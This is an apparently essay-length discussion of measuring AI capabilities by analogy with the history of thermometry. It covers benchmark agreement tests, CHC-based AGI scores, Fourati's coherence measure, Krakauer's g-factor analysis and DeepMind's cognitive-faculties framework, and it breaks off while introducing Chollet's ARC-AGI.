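If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer are both marked 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, with 100 equal degrees between the marks, they will disagree at temperatures in between. According to figures from Chang's book in the NYU slides, when the mercury thermometer reads 25, 50 and 75, the alcohol one reads 22, 44 and 70, and one filled with water reads 5, 26 and 57.

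These liquids cannot all expand evenly as they get hotter. To find out which one does, an experimenter would have to compare each liquid's height with the true temperature, which requires a thermometer the experimenter already trusts. The experimenter infers the temperature *X* from the height *Y* by a rule, *X* = *f*(*Y*). Checking the rule requires values of both, but the rule is the only source of values for *X*. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws).

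Evaluators of AI face the same circular problem. To tell whether a benchmark score rises in step with reasoning ability, they would need to measure reasoning ability another way, which would be another test.

De Luc tried to escape the circle by mixing water. Equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, so the best thermometer is the one that reads closest to 50. Mercury read about 48 degrees, compared with 42 for alcohol and 24 for water. (These figures are converted from De Luc's 80-degree scale.) But the method assumes that warming water by one degree always takes the same amount of heat, which theorists disputed. The chemist John Dalton argued on theoretical grounds that the mixtures were really hotter than De Luc calculated, while René-Just Haüy, who held a rival version of the caloric theory, argued that they were colder.

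### Regnault's test

In the 1840s, the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault got further by setting a more modest goal. He tested only whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how he made them, and did not try to show that any thermometer gave the true temperature. Nothing can have two temperatures at once, so if thermometers of one type disagree, they cannot all be right.

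Mercury thermometers failed the test of agreeing with each other. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers agreed much better. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and their readings stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. He had used mercury thermometers inside the apparatus to find the temperature of the air in some thin tubes, but this was acceptable because the tubes held little air and the test was whether the final readings agreed.

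Passing the test doesn't prove that a thermometer is right, because two instruments can share an error. Regnault was also partly lucky that the test produced a clear result. Several types of thermometer might have passed it and still disagreed with one another, and then he would have had no way to choose.

### Kelvin's scale

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a temperature scale that did not depend on any particular substance. He started from an ideal engine that Sadi Carnot had described in 1824, which takes in heat at one temperature, does some work and gives off heat at a lower temperature. Carnot had proved that the engine's efficiency depends only on the two temperatures, not on the substance inside it.

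On Kelvin's first scale, of 1848, every degree was worth the same amount of work. This scale differed a good deal from the usual one, and 200 degrees on an air thermometer came to only about 180. Then James Joule convinced Kelvin that an engine turns some of its heat into work instead of merely passing it on, and in 1854 Kelvin changed the definition. On the new scale, the two temperatures are in the same proportion as the heat taken in and the heat given off:

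*T*₁/*T*₂ = *Q*₁/*Q*₂

If the engine takes in 400 units of heat from a boiler and gives off 300 to a condenser, the boiler's temperature is four-thirds of the condenser's. If the condenser is at 300 degrees above absolute zero, the boiler is at 400.

Nobody can build Carnot's engine, because it has to run without friction or any other loss. Kelvin and Joule instead measured how much real gases cool when they flow through a narrow opening, which an ideal gas would not do, and used the result to correct the air thermometer. The NYU slides give corrections of at most about 0.04 degrees for temperatures below 100°C and about 0.4 degrees at 300°C. Regnault had chosen the air thermometer without relying on a theory of heat, and it agreed with the later theory to within half a degree.

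Kelvin and Joule's method was still circular, because they needed temperature readings to work out how to correct temperature readings. Physicists can deal with this by repeatedly correcting the thermometer, using the corrected one to estimate the correction again, and checking whether the changes keep getting smaller. Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard they cannot fully justify, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

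Isaac writes that each stage of this history required an advance in theory, beginning with the idea that whatever makes liquids expand also makes things feel warm. The history therefore doesn't show that measurement can do without theory. In other cases the theory came well before good measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that this is the normal order. Kuhn's example was Dalton's law that the weights of elements in a compound are in whole-number proportions. The law conflicted with some of the best measurements of the time, and chemists improved their techniques by assuming it was true.

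But the idea that expansion and warmth have one cause is a very small part of a theory of heat, and Dalton's law is a very small part of a theory of matter. If measuring progress in AI is like measuring temperature, evaluators need some theory, but they can start with much less than a complete account of the mind.

### Two benchmarks and five systems

Regnault's test carries over to benchmarks fairly directly. Suppose two teams have each written a benchmark of "reasoning", and five AI systems take both, with these invented scores:

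| System | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 61 |
| B | 82 | 78 |
| C | 75 | 55 |
| D | 66 | 74 |
| E | 58 | 68 |

Five systems make ten pairs. The two benchmarks rank five of the pairs in the same order (A and C, B and C, B and D, B and E, D and E) and the other five in opposite orders. Two random orderings would also match on five pairs on average. Either at least one benchmark is a bad measure of reasoning, or "reasoning" refers to more than one ability.

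The evaluators can vary a benchmark as Regnault varied the glass. Suppose they put new names and numbers into the questions of Benchmark 1, and A drops to 63 and C to 52 while the other scores stay the same. The original questions were probably in the training data of A and C. The order on Benchmark 1 is now B, D, A, E, C, which matches the order on Benchmark 2 for nine of the ten pairs. The evaluators have found a fault and largely repaired it without a theory of how people reason.

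The test is weaker here than it was for Regnault. He compared readings in degrees, but these benchmarks have no common unit, so the evaluators can compare only how the benchmarks rank the systems. As with Kearns's factor model, the agreement might also mostly reflect the size of the models rather than their reasoning, since larger models know more.

Agreement is better evidence when it comes from very different methods. In 1837 Claude Pouillet wanted to know the temperature at which mercury freezes, which a mercury thermometer can't measure because its own mercury would freeze. He used a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current through a junction of two metals, after checking it against an air thermometer. It gave −40.5°C, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. It would be a strange coincidence if methods based on expanding air, expanding alcohol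 and an electric current were all wrong by the same amount.

For AI, the counterpart might be a benchmark, a trial on real jobs and an inspection of the models' internals that all rank the same systems in the same order. Evaluators will need something like this for abilities beyond the human range, where there are no human scores to set the scale.

### People as the fixed point

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* cites Chang's book to argue that many scales rest on agreed reference points rather than ground truth. It proposes using the world's population as the reference for AI.

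The researchers began with 18 existing scales for abilities and kinds of knowledge, each with levels from 0 to 5. A language model uses a written rubric to rate each test question on every scale. The scales' designers had assumed, as a rule of thumb, that a tenth as many people can answer questions at each level as at the level below.

To check this, the researchers needed to know how many people can answer each question. They collected human results from school tests and reasoning tests, but the people who took them were not typical of humanity. PISA, for example, is for 15-year-olds. The researchers therefore asked language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly, taking into account factors such as age, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school.

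Nobody can check those estimates directly, so the researchers tested the method on cases where they knew the answer. They gave the models the results of a subgroup, such as younger people, and asked them to estimate the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the models were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroups' own results were off by about 7. The models did much worse on TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, where their average error was 12 to 16 points. Their TIMSS estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted results. The adjustment therefore helped on ICAR but seems to have made the estimates worse on TIMSS, and estimating results for all of humanity from a school test is a much bigger extrapolation than estimating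 them for everyone who took the test.

With these estimates, the scales turned out to be very uneven. Each step up in knowledge cuts the share of people who succeed to about a fifth, but each step in "volume" cuts it to about 1/32. After three steps, the share has fallen by a factor of about 130 for knowledge and 33,000 for volume, so a system at level 4 on both would be far more unusual in one respect than in the other. On comprehension and spatial reasoning, the higher levels were hardly any harder for people. On social cognition they came out easier, probably because there were too few difficult questions. (Water thermometers have a similar fault. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4°C, so the level falls when it ought to rise.)

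The researchers expect readers to find the method circular, and they reply with an analogy. One could choose the average human foot as a unit of length, use it to measure people's feet, and then measure other things with it. This is a good answer about units, but a foot-long ruler works on a plank because feet and planks have length in the same sense. People who doubt that AI is approaching general intelligence doubt that people and machines reason in the same sense, and choosing a unit won't persuade them. The researchers have a better argument in earlier findings that questions that are hard for people also tend to be hard for AI systems, at least on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams.

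### Freiesleben's network

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, wants researchers to begin with more structure than this. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), he argues that a word like "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, the web of testable relations that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described in 1955. For example, people who reason well should be good at logic puzzles and planning, and will probably have good working memories, but they need not be good at understanding emotions. Without such a network, a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark shows that a model did well on those questions, but not what else to expect of it.

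Freiesleben considers two other accounts of what makes a test valid. Denny Borsboom's requires that the test-taker have the ability and that the ability cause the score. Freiesleben thinks this is too demanding for language models, because researchers who study their internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as doing addition or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask instead whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives researchers little help in saying what reasoning is.

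In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers first write down the network and then build benchmarks for the narrow tasks in it, such as continuing a number sequence. They check that different benchmarks of the same task agree, which is Regnault's test again. Next they combine the task scores into a score for reasoning and check across many models whether reasoning is related to the other abilities as the network predicts. If it isn't, a benchmark is bad, the network is wrong, or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since methods for designing benchmarks are still immature.

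Freiesleben asks for the best available theory, not a finished one, and expects researchers to revise it. He recommends starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which sorts human abilities into broad and narrow ones and describes how they correlate. It has a lot of evidence behind it, and people will understand "reasoning" in the human sense anyway. But Freiesleben says the right network for language models may turn out to be different, so the theory need not remain a theory of humans. CHC also doesn't explain how any of the abilities works, so it is much closer to a taxonomy of abilities than to a mechanistic account of the mind.

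The extra structure does make failures harder to interpret. Regnault assumed only that a thing has one temperature at a time, so when the mercury thermometers disagreed, the fault had to be in the thermometers. A researcher who assumes CHC might find a model with excellent reasoning and very poor working memory, a combination that some studies cited by Freiesleben suggest is real. In that case, the tests may be bad, or the model may be unlike a person.

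Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that even a good network would not show how a model performs in use. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up content) because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. Reynolds's explanation of why benchmark scores can mislead in this way resembles the case of the thermometers that agree at 0 and 100 but not at 50. The same scores can fit both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at answering questions about a text someone has supplied" equally well, and more questions of the same kind won't show which description is right. Testing the kind of case one cares about will, with or without a theory of reasoning. That advice is useful for a law firm but less so for judging general AI, where the cases that matter include ones nobody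 has thought of yet.

Current practice falls well short of what Freiesleben or Reynolds wants. Freiesleben cites Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks as evidence that many benchmarks also measure abilities unrelated to their target. Most of the 445 lacked even a human fixed point. Some of the faults the review found, such as awkward answer formats, are easy to fix without a theory of the mind.

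### Where AI is not like heat

When two objects touch, heat flows from the hotter one to the colder one, so which one is hotter does not depend on the choice of thermometer. Nothing similar settles whether a chess program is more intelligent than a language model that plays chess badly but writes good letters. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) makes the related point that AI's many attributes overlap or lack clear definitions, and that there may be little theoretical basis for combining or even ordering them.

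The philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt think that some concepts, such as poverty or the quality of a PhD programme, have too many sides to measure on a single scale. General intelligence may be another, as Gopnik's doubts about it suggest, unless a single general factor turns out to fit the scores of AI systems well.

Even a single ability may not come in equal units. Joel Michell complains, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that psychologists have never seriously tested whether the attributes they measure are quantities at all. The Rasch model, one of the simplest they use, sets the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equal to the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and another to 88%. Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh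 reply to Michell that a model like this can fail to fit people's answers, so a good fit is some indirect evidence that the ability is a quantity. But a model that fits people might not fit machines.

AI systems also differ from boiling water in that developers train them to do well on tests. Freiesleben notes that a valid test must be independent of those who take it, and that language models' training data may include many of the items in psychologists' tests.

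A good exam score predicts a person's success at other things partly because people usually see the questions for the first time in the exam room, and nobody can memorise a large part of everything ever published. These facts do not hold for language models, so the prediction may fail for them, just as steam stopped being a reliable fixed point once Aitken removed the dust from it.

Physicists also had more than two centuries to correct their thermometers, and the properties of water and mercury stayed the same throughout. Evaluators have to correct their benchmarks while developers keep changing the systems, often to score better on those same benchmarks. Keeping the questions secret helps, but developers can still train on similar questions.

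## Two yardsticks taken from psychology: the 2025 definition of AGI and Google DeepMind's framework

Before Freiesleben recommended starting from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, 33 researchers had already used it to create a score for AI. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its successor GPT-5 at 57%, where 100% means AGI. Five months later, Google DeepMind published its own list of human abilities and a plan for testing AI systems on them. Both groups use psychology to decide what to test without waiting for an explanation of how the mind works.

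### Where the list of abilities comes from

CHC theory grew out of the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in many populations and with many sets of tests.

Psychologists get from correlations to a list of abilities by using factor analysis, a family of methods for finding a few hidden dimensions that would account for many scores. Suppose a large group of people takes two verbal tests and two spatial tests. The two verbal tests have a correlation of 0.6, as do the two spatial tests, but each verbal test has a correlation of only 0.3 with each spatial test. Principal component analysis, one of the simplest methods, finds the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible.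 Here that sum is the total score, which captures 55% of the variation. The next best is the verbal total minus the spatial total, which captures another 25%. A psychologist might conclude that these people differ in one general ability and also in whether they are relatively better at verbal or spatial tasks.

In 1993 John Carroll published a survey of several decades of such studies and arranged the results in three layers. The top layer is the general factor, *g*. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned). The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture quickly. CHC theory merges Carroll's scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, although Horn did not believe in *g*. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give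 to one person at a time now follow CHC theory more or less closely.

All of this describes how scores vary between people, not what happens inside any of them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a real capacity that would cause the pattern. Spearman believed in such a capacity and thought of it as mental energy, while Arthur Jensen thought it was the speed or efficiency of the brain. But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the pattern can arise without any general capacity. If 100 small mental processes vary independently from person to person, and each test draws on a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25 processes and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5. A more recent proposal is that the pattern arises because abilities help each other grow during childhood, as when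 good readers pick up more general knowledge.

More than a century of test scores has not settled which of these explanations is right, so CHC theory remains a taxonomy.

A method that depends on differences between people will also miss the abilities they have in common. If every adult did equally well at a task, such as walking down a crowded pavement, scores on it could not correlate with anything, and no factor for it would appear. This hardly matters for comparing people, but a machine may lack the very abilities that all people share.

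### Turning the list into a score

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI with abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The group includes Kevin McGrew, one of the main developers of CHC theory, and also Gary Marcus. They chose ten domains, most of them close to CHC's broad abilities, and gave each a maximum of 10 points:

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
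|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count the letter "r" in "raspberry" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a word problem about buying pens | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule for sorting cards | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user gave earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
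| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a shape that matches another after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two nonsense words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%, and some later work uses that figure.

Each domain is divided into smaller parts. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and for adapting to feedback. A system must score above 85% on a benchmark about everyday physics and above 80% on one about everyday morality to get the 2 points for common sense. For the 2 science points, it needs the top grade in two subjects in the Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university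 credit. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but let graders replace the datasets with better tests as they appear. Graders should also reword questions to check that a model hasn't memorised the answers. Two graders could therefore arrive at somewhat different totals.

A score based on CHC theory covers cognitive abilities much more fully than a typical set of benchmarks does. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the other 70. A developer who mostly tested models on mathematics and code would have missed most of these weaknesses. The most striking result is the zero for memory storage, although people could have noticed that chatbots forget things after using one for a few weeks.

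CHC does not determine the weights, such as 1 point for planning and 3 for writing, or equal weight for each of the ten domains. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable, and the choice noticeably affects the scores. For example, one could argue for counting knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics as a single domain, because all three depend heavily on what a system has learned. With the resulting eight equally weighted domains, GPT-4 would score 19% and GPT-5 would score 47%.

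The human end of the scale is also an assumption, because Hendrycks and colleagues set the pass marks themselves and did not give the whole battery to a sample of well-educated adults. They explain that 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a degree. Plenty of graduates would fall short of 100% because they could not solve competition geometry problems or a calculus question. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it has 57% of the abilities of an ordinary educated person.

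It is also hard to tell whether a machine has an ability or is compensating for the lack of it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for when a strength hides a weakness. A model that cannot store new memories may reread a very long record of earlier work each time it answers. A model that recalls facts unreliably may look them up. They argue that these workarounds can make a system look more general than it is, and that rereading becomes impractical for jobs that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

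Krakauer objects to testing models without their usual tools, comparing this to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. CHC theory can't settle whether a notebook counts as memory, because it was based on tests that people took without notebooks. It might be more useful to give the system a job lasting several weeks and see whether the notebook is good enough for the work.

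A system's score in a domain also stops rising once it reaches the human level. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so later progress in mathematics could not add a point. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from an organisation of AGI researchers, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. It also reports OpenAI's announcement that a stronger internal model had generated a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Results like these would not change the total. That is reasonable for a measure of human-level breadth, but people who quote the number as a general measure of AI progress may not realise it has this limit.

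In August 2026, the project's website, where Hendrycks and colleagues publish their scores, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best-known percentage for progress toward AGI therefore describes a model from 2025, and the website doesn't show how the models of 2026 do on the seven weaker domains. When the AGI Society compared Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence in September, it noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions.

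### Adding and multiplying

Adding up the domains lets a strength compensate for a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage at all, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the arithmetic instead, replacing the ordinary average with the generalised mean:

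AGI*ₚ* = [(*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

Here *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the domain scores, from 0 to 100, and *p* controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. When *p* is 0, the formula breaks down and the geometric mean takes its place (multiply the *n* scores together and take the *n*th root). When *p* is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Since it isn't obvious which *p* is right, Fourati averages the results over the whole range from −1 to 1:

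AGI_AUC = ½ ∫₋₁¹ AGI*ₚ* d*p*

If a test had only two domains, a system that scored 90 in one and 10 in the other would have an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of √(90 × 10) = 30, and a harmonic mean of 2/(1/90 + 1/10) = 18. Its average over the whole range of *p* would be 31.5. A system that scored 50 in both domains would get 50 for every value of *p*, so it would tie with the first system on the ordinary average but be well ahead on the average over *p*.

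On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%. Fourati thinks the lower figures are more realistic because abilities depend on each other and the weakest one limits the rest. As further support, Fourati notes that 24% is close to what versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak evidence because the two percentages have no common unit, and they would not have matched if the puzzles had been slightly easier or harder.

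A bigger problem is that a single zero makes the geometric mean zero however good the other scores are, and GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage. Fourati therefore counts a zero as one millionth of full marks. With the domain scores in the table above, this makes GPT-5's geometric mean about 15. If a zero counted as one hundredth of full marks, the geometric mean would be 39, and the final score would be about 36% instead of 24%. Nobody knows whether GPT-5's memory storage is a millionth or a hundredth as good as a person's, or what either comparison would mean.

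How to combine the domain scores depends on how abilities work together. CHC theory has no rule for this, which is the same gap as in Goertzel and Wigmore's case of the ten components, where nobody could interpret a score of 25 without knowing how the components combine. Evidence from real people is mixed. In 1953 an operation for epilepsy left Henry Molaison almost unable to form new memories of facts and events, but his IQ afterwards was slightly above average. Someone with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would get 90% by addition and about 38% on Fourati's measure. Molaison's ability to reason and hold a conversation fits the higher figure better, but he depended on other people's care for the rest of his life, which fits the lower one.

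### Whether AI scores have the human structure

Using a score based on CHC means assuming that the abilities psychologists found in people are sensible units for describing machines. Researchers can check this by treating each AI model as a test-taker and analysing the models' scores the way psychologists analyse people's.

Krakauer did this with 39 language models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Developers had published scores for fewer than half of the model-benchmark pairs, so the main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: general knowledge, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first principal component captured 90% of the variation between models, compared with the usual 40% to 60% in people.

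The general factor looks much stronger in AI models than in people partly because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, just as fifteen-year-olds are better than eight-year-olds at nearly every test. Psychologists therefore compare children with others of the same age. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the general factor's share dropped from 90% to 77%.

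The largest study that Krakauer cites, Ilić and Gignac (2024), found a lower figure. Across 12 benchmarks and 591 models, its general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation, not far above the human range. Ilić and Gignac interpreted this factor as general *achievement* rather than general intelligence. Models differed in how much they had learned, with little sign of a separate ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Kearns's factor model points in a similar direction, since its main factor mostly reflected each model's size.

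A strong general factor doesn't show that any particular model is generally intelligent. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on every benchmark. A single component would capture all the variation between them, but all three would still be bad at everything. The factor describes how scores vary together across a group of test-takers. Krakauer proposes that a claim about approaching AGI should be a claim that one component is coming to dominate this variation. But a system that matched people at everything would be AGI in the usual sense whether or not other models' scores correlated. The factor is more useful for prediction, because when scores rise and fall together, evaluators can estimate a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others.

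The "fall" in the title of Krakauer's paper comes from splitting the models by release date. This analysis uses four benchmarks, leaving out graduate-level science:

| Release period | Models | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer attributes the decline to a change in how companies build models. At first they all used much the same method, training larger networks on more text, so their models improved at everything together. Later they began to specialise, for example by training some models to reason at length before answering.

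The samples are far too small to establish this. In an appendix, Krakauer tests how large the first component can become by chance. He shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models 10,000 times, which destroys any real relation between benchmarks. With seven models, the first component reached 64% or more in about one shuffle in twenty. Chance has an even larger effect with four models, so a result of 64% is compatible with no general factor. It is also compatible with a strong one, because a true correlation of 0.9 can easily come out near 0.4 in a sample of four. Krakauer calls the result for the last period descriptive and says that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

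A comparison on all five benchmarks, with seven models in each of the two earlier periods, shows a fall from 92% to 77%. This is somewhat better evidence, but saturation could produce the same decline, because differences between models on a saturated benchmark are largely noise, and noise on one benchmark doesn't correlate with noise on another. The small samples do support the existence of a general factor, which was stronger than chance would explain in both periods that had enough models to test.

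Krakauer also concludes that models trade abilities off against each other, for instance knowledge against programming, because most correlations between benchmarks turn negative after subtracting the general factor. However, the subtraction would produce negative correlations anyway. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the general factor, so the remainders of a model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and if one is high, the others must be low on average. For five equally variable numbers that add up to zero, the average correlation is exactly −0.25, and Krakauer found an average of −0.24.

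In these remainders, competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, while grade-school mathematics grouped with programming. Hendrycks and colleagues put both kinds of mathematics in the same domain, as CHC theory would suggest. If the same split appeared among hundreds of models, it would be a reason to group AI abilities differently from human ones. But the split might only reflect how hard the benchmarks are, and 19 models are too few to tell.

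### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI in 2023, before it had a set of tests for measuring systems against it. *Levels of AGI* rates a system on how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. A general system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person or a little better, and "Competent" if it matches at least half of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Higher levels require it to match 90% or 99% of skilled adults, or to outperform all of them. DeepMind rated the chatbots of the time "Emerging".

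Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that what most people had meant by AGI corresponds to DeepMind's "Competent" level. The paper also argues that DeepMind's levels and the CHC score measure different quantities. A system could be "Competent" at most tasks and still score zero on long-term memory storage.

To place a system on the levels, someone has to decide which tasks to use and find out how well people do them. The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues is a plan for doing both. Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties:

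- perception;
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between tasks.

The last two faculties are problem solving and social cognition, which Burnell and colleagues call composite faculties because they draw on several of the others.

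This list is quite different from the one in the 2025 definition, although both come from research on people. Psychology therefore narrows down the choice of abilities without settling it. Attention, metacognition and social cognition have no domain of their own in the 2025 score. Speed makes up a tenth of that score, but Burnell and colleagues measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Planning is worth only 1 point out of 100 in the 2025 definition but is a major part of one faculty in DeepMind's framework, so a system that plans badly could have a serious weakness under DeepMind's framework while losing almost nothing on the 2025 score. One reason for the difference is that the 2025 definition relies on CHC theory, which comes mostly from test scores, while Burnell and colleagues also drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of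 patients.

Burnell and colleagues are also more careful not to assume that machines work like people. The 2025 definition treats working memory and long-term memory as separate domains. Burnell and colleagues treat that division as a fact about the human brain that may not hold for AI, and they would measure how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. They also include the direct reading of digital text, which people can't do. But they don't entirely keep to their rule of looking only at what a system accomplishes, because their definition of reasoning usually excludes automatic pattern matching. Whether a model is reasoning or matching patterns depends on how it gets its answers, and the framework's tests record only the answers.

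The protocol has three stages. First, evaluators test the system on a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check them. They should also vary in format and in difficulty for people. Evaluators then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each of the ten faculties and present the results as a profile.

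The human sample is the main improvement on the 2025 definition, because real people's scores would replace pass marks that the designers chose. Reporting a profile also avoids weighting the ten faculties against each other, but evaluators still have to weight abilities within a faculty. To give a single percentage for executive functions, for example, they have to decide how much planning should count compared with resisting impulses.

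Percentiles can also make a system sound more ordinary than it is. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but few people score above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, the figure would be one in eleven. Evaluators can use the psychology of individual differences to find out how common such a profile is among people.

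The framework rests on what Burnell and colleagues call a hypothesis, that these ten faculties matter for what a system can do in practice. They expect a system weak in any one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate the connection. They also recommend testing systems directly on the jobs people want them to do. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, so it reports no results for actual models.

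### What the contest produced

Researchers first had to write many of the tests. Burnell and colleagues judged that the gaps in testing were largest for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In March 2026 they gave the public a month to design benchmarks for these five faculties in a contest on the data-science site Kaggle, with $200,000 in prizes.

In *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), one entrant describes testing executive functions by asking models to draw up staff rotas. The problems ranged from 105 to 3,360 slots. The entrant scored each answer from 0 to 100 against the best possible rota, which a standard optimisation program can find. The models averaged 81.5 on small problems, 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones.

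GPT-5.4 scored 85.4 on medium problems and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53.6, but on large problems Claude led by 47.6 to 31.2. Which model plans better depends on the size of the plan. A single average score for executive functions would hide this difference, and it would depend on how many large problems the evaluator included.

Because the best possible rota sets the top of the scale, the benchmark can also rank models without any human data. But the optimisation program gets full marks by definition, and no psychologist would credit it with executive functions. A person producing a perfect rota by hand would have to plan, keep track of many constraints and resist giving up, while a program can do it by calculation alone. A language model's score might reflect something like human planning or something closer to what the optimiser does. To find out, evaluators could check whether the models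 that write good rotas also do well at other kinds of planning, such as organising a trip or revising a project after a setback. DeepMind's protocol would also require human scores, which are hard to collect for a problem with 3,360 slots.

One official winner was a team that entered the metacognition and executive functions tracks and won a prize in the second, as one member recounts in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, some people complained that one of the four grand prizes had gone to "blatant AI slop". This complaint is about who or what wrote the entry, but a benchmark written by AI could still be good. Evaluators could learn more by applying Regnault's test to the entries and checking whether the benchmarks of executive functions rank the same models in roughly the same order.

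## Yardsticks with little or no theory of the mind: ARC-AGI, task length and the employment test

DeepMind's ten faculties and the ten domains of the 2025 definition both come from decades of psychological research. Other yardsticks need far less of it. ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, draws on one theory from the study of infants. Other researchers count the jobs a machine can do, or measure how long people take to do the tasks it can complete.

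### Skill, and how fast a system acquires it

François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure progress by skill at particular tasks, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or hand-written rules. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game and is probably good at learning other things too, but a chess program's skill may reflect only its programmers' intelligence.

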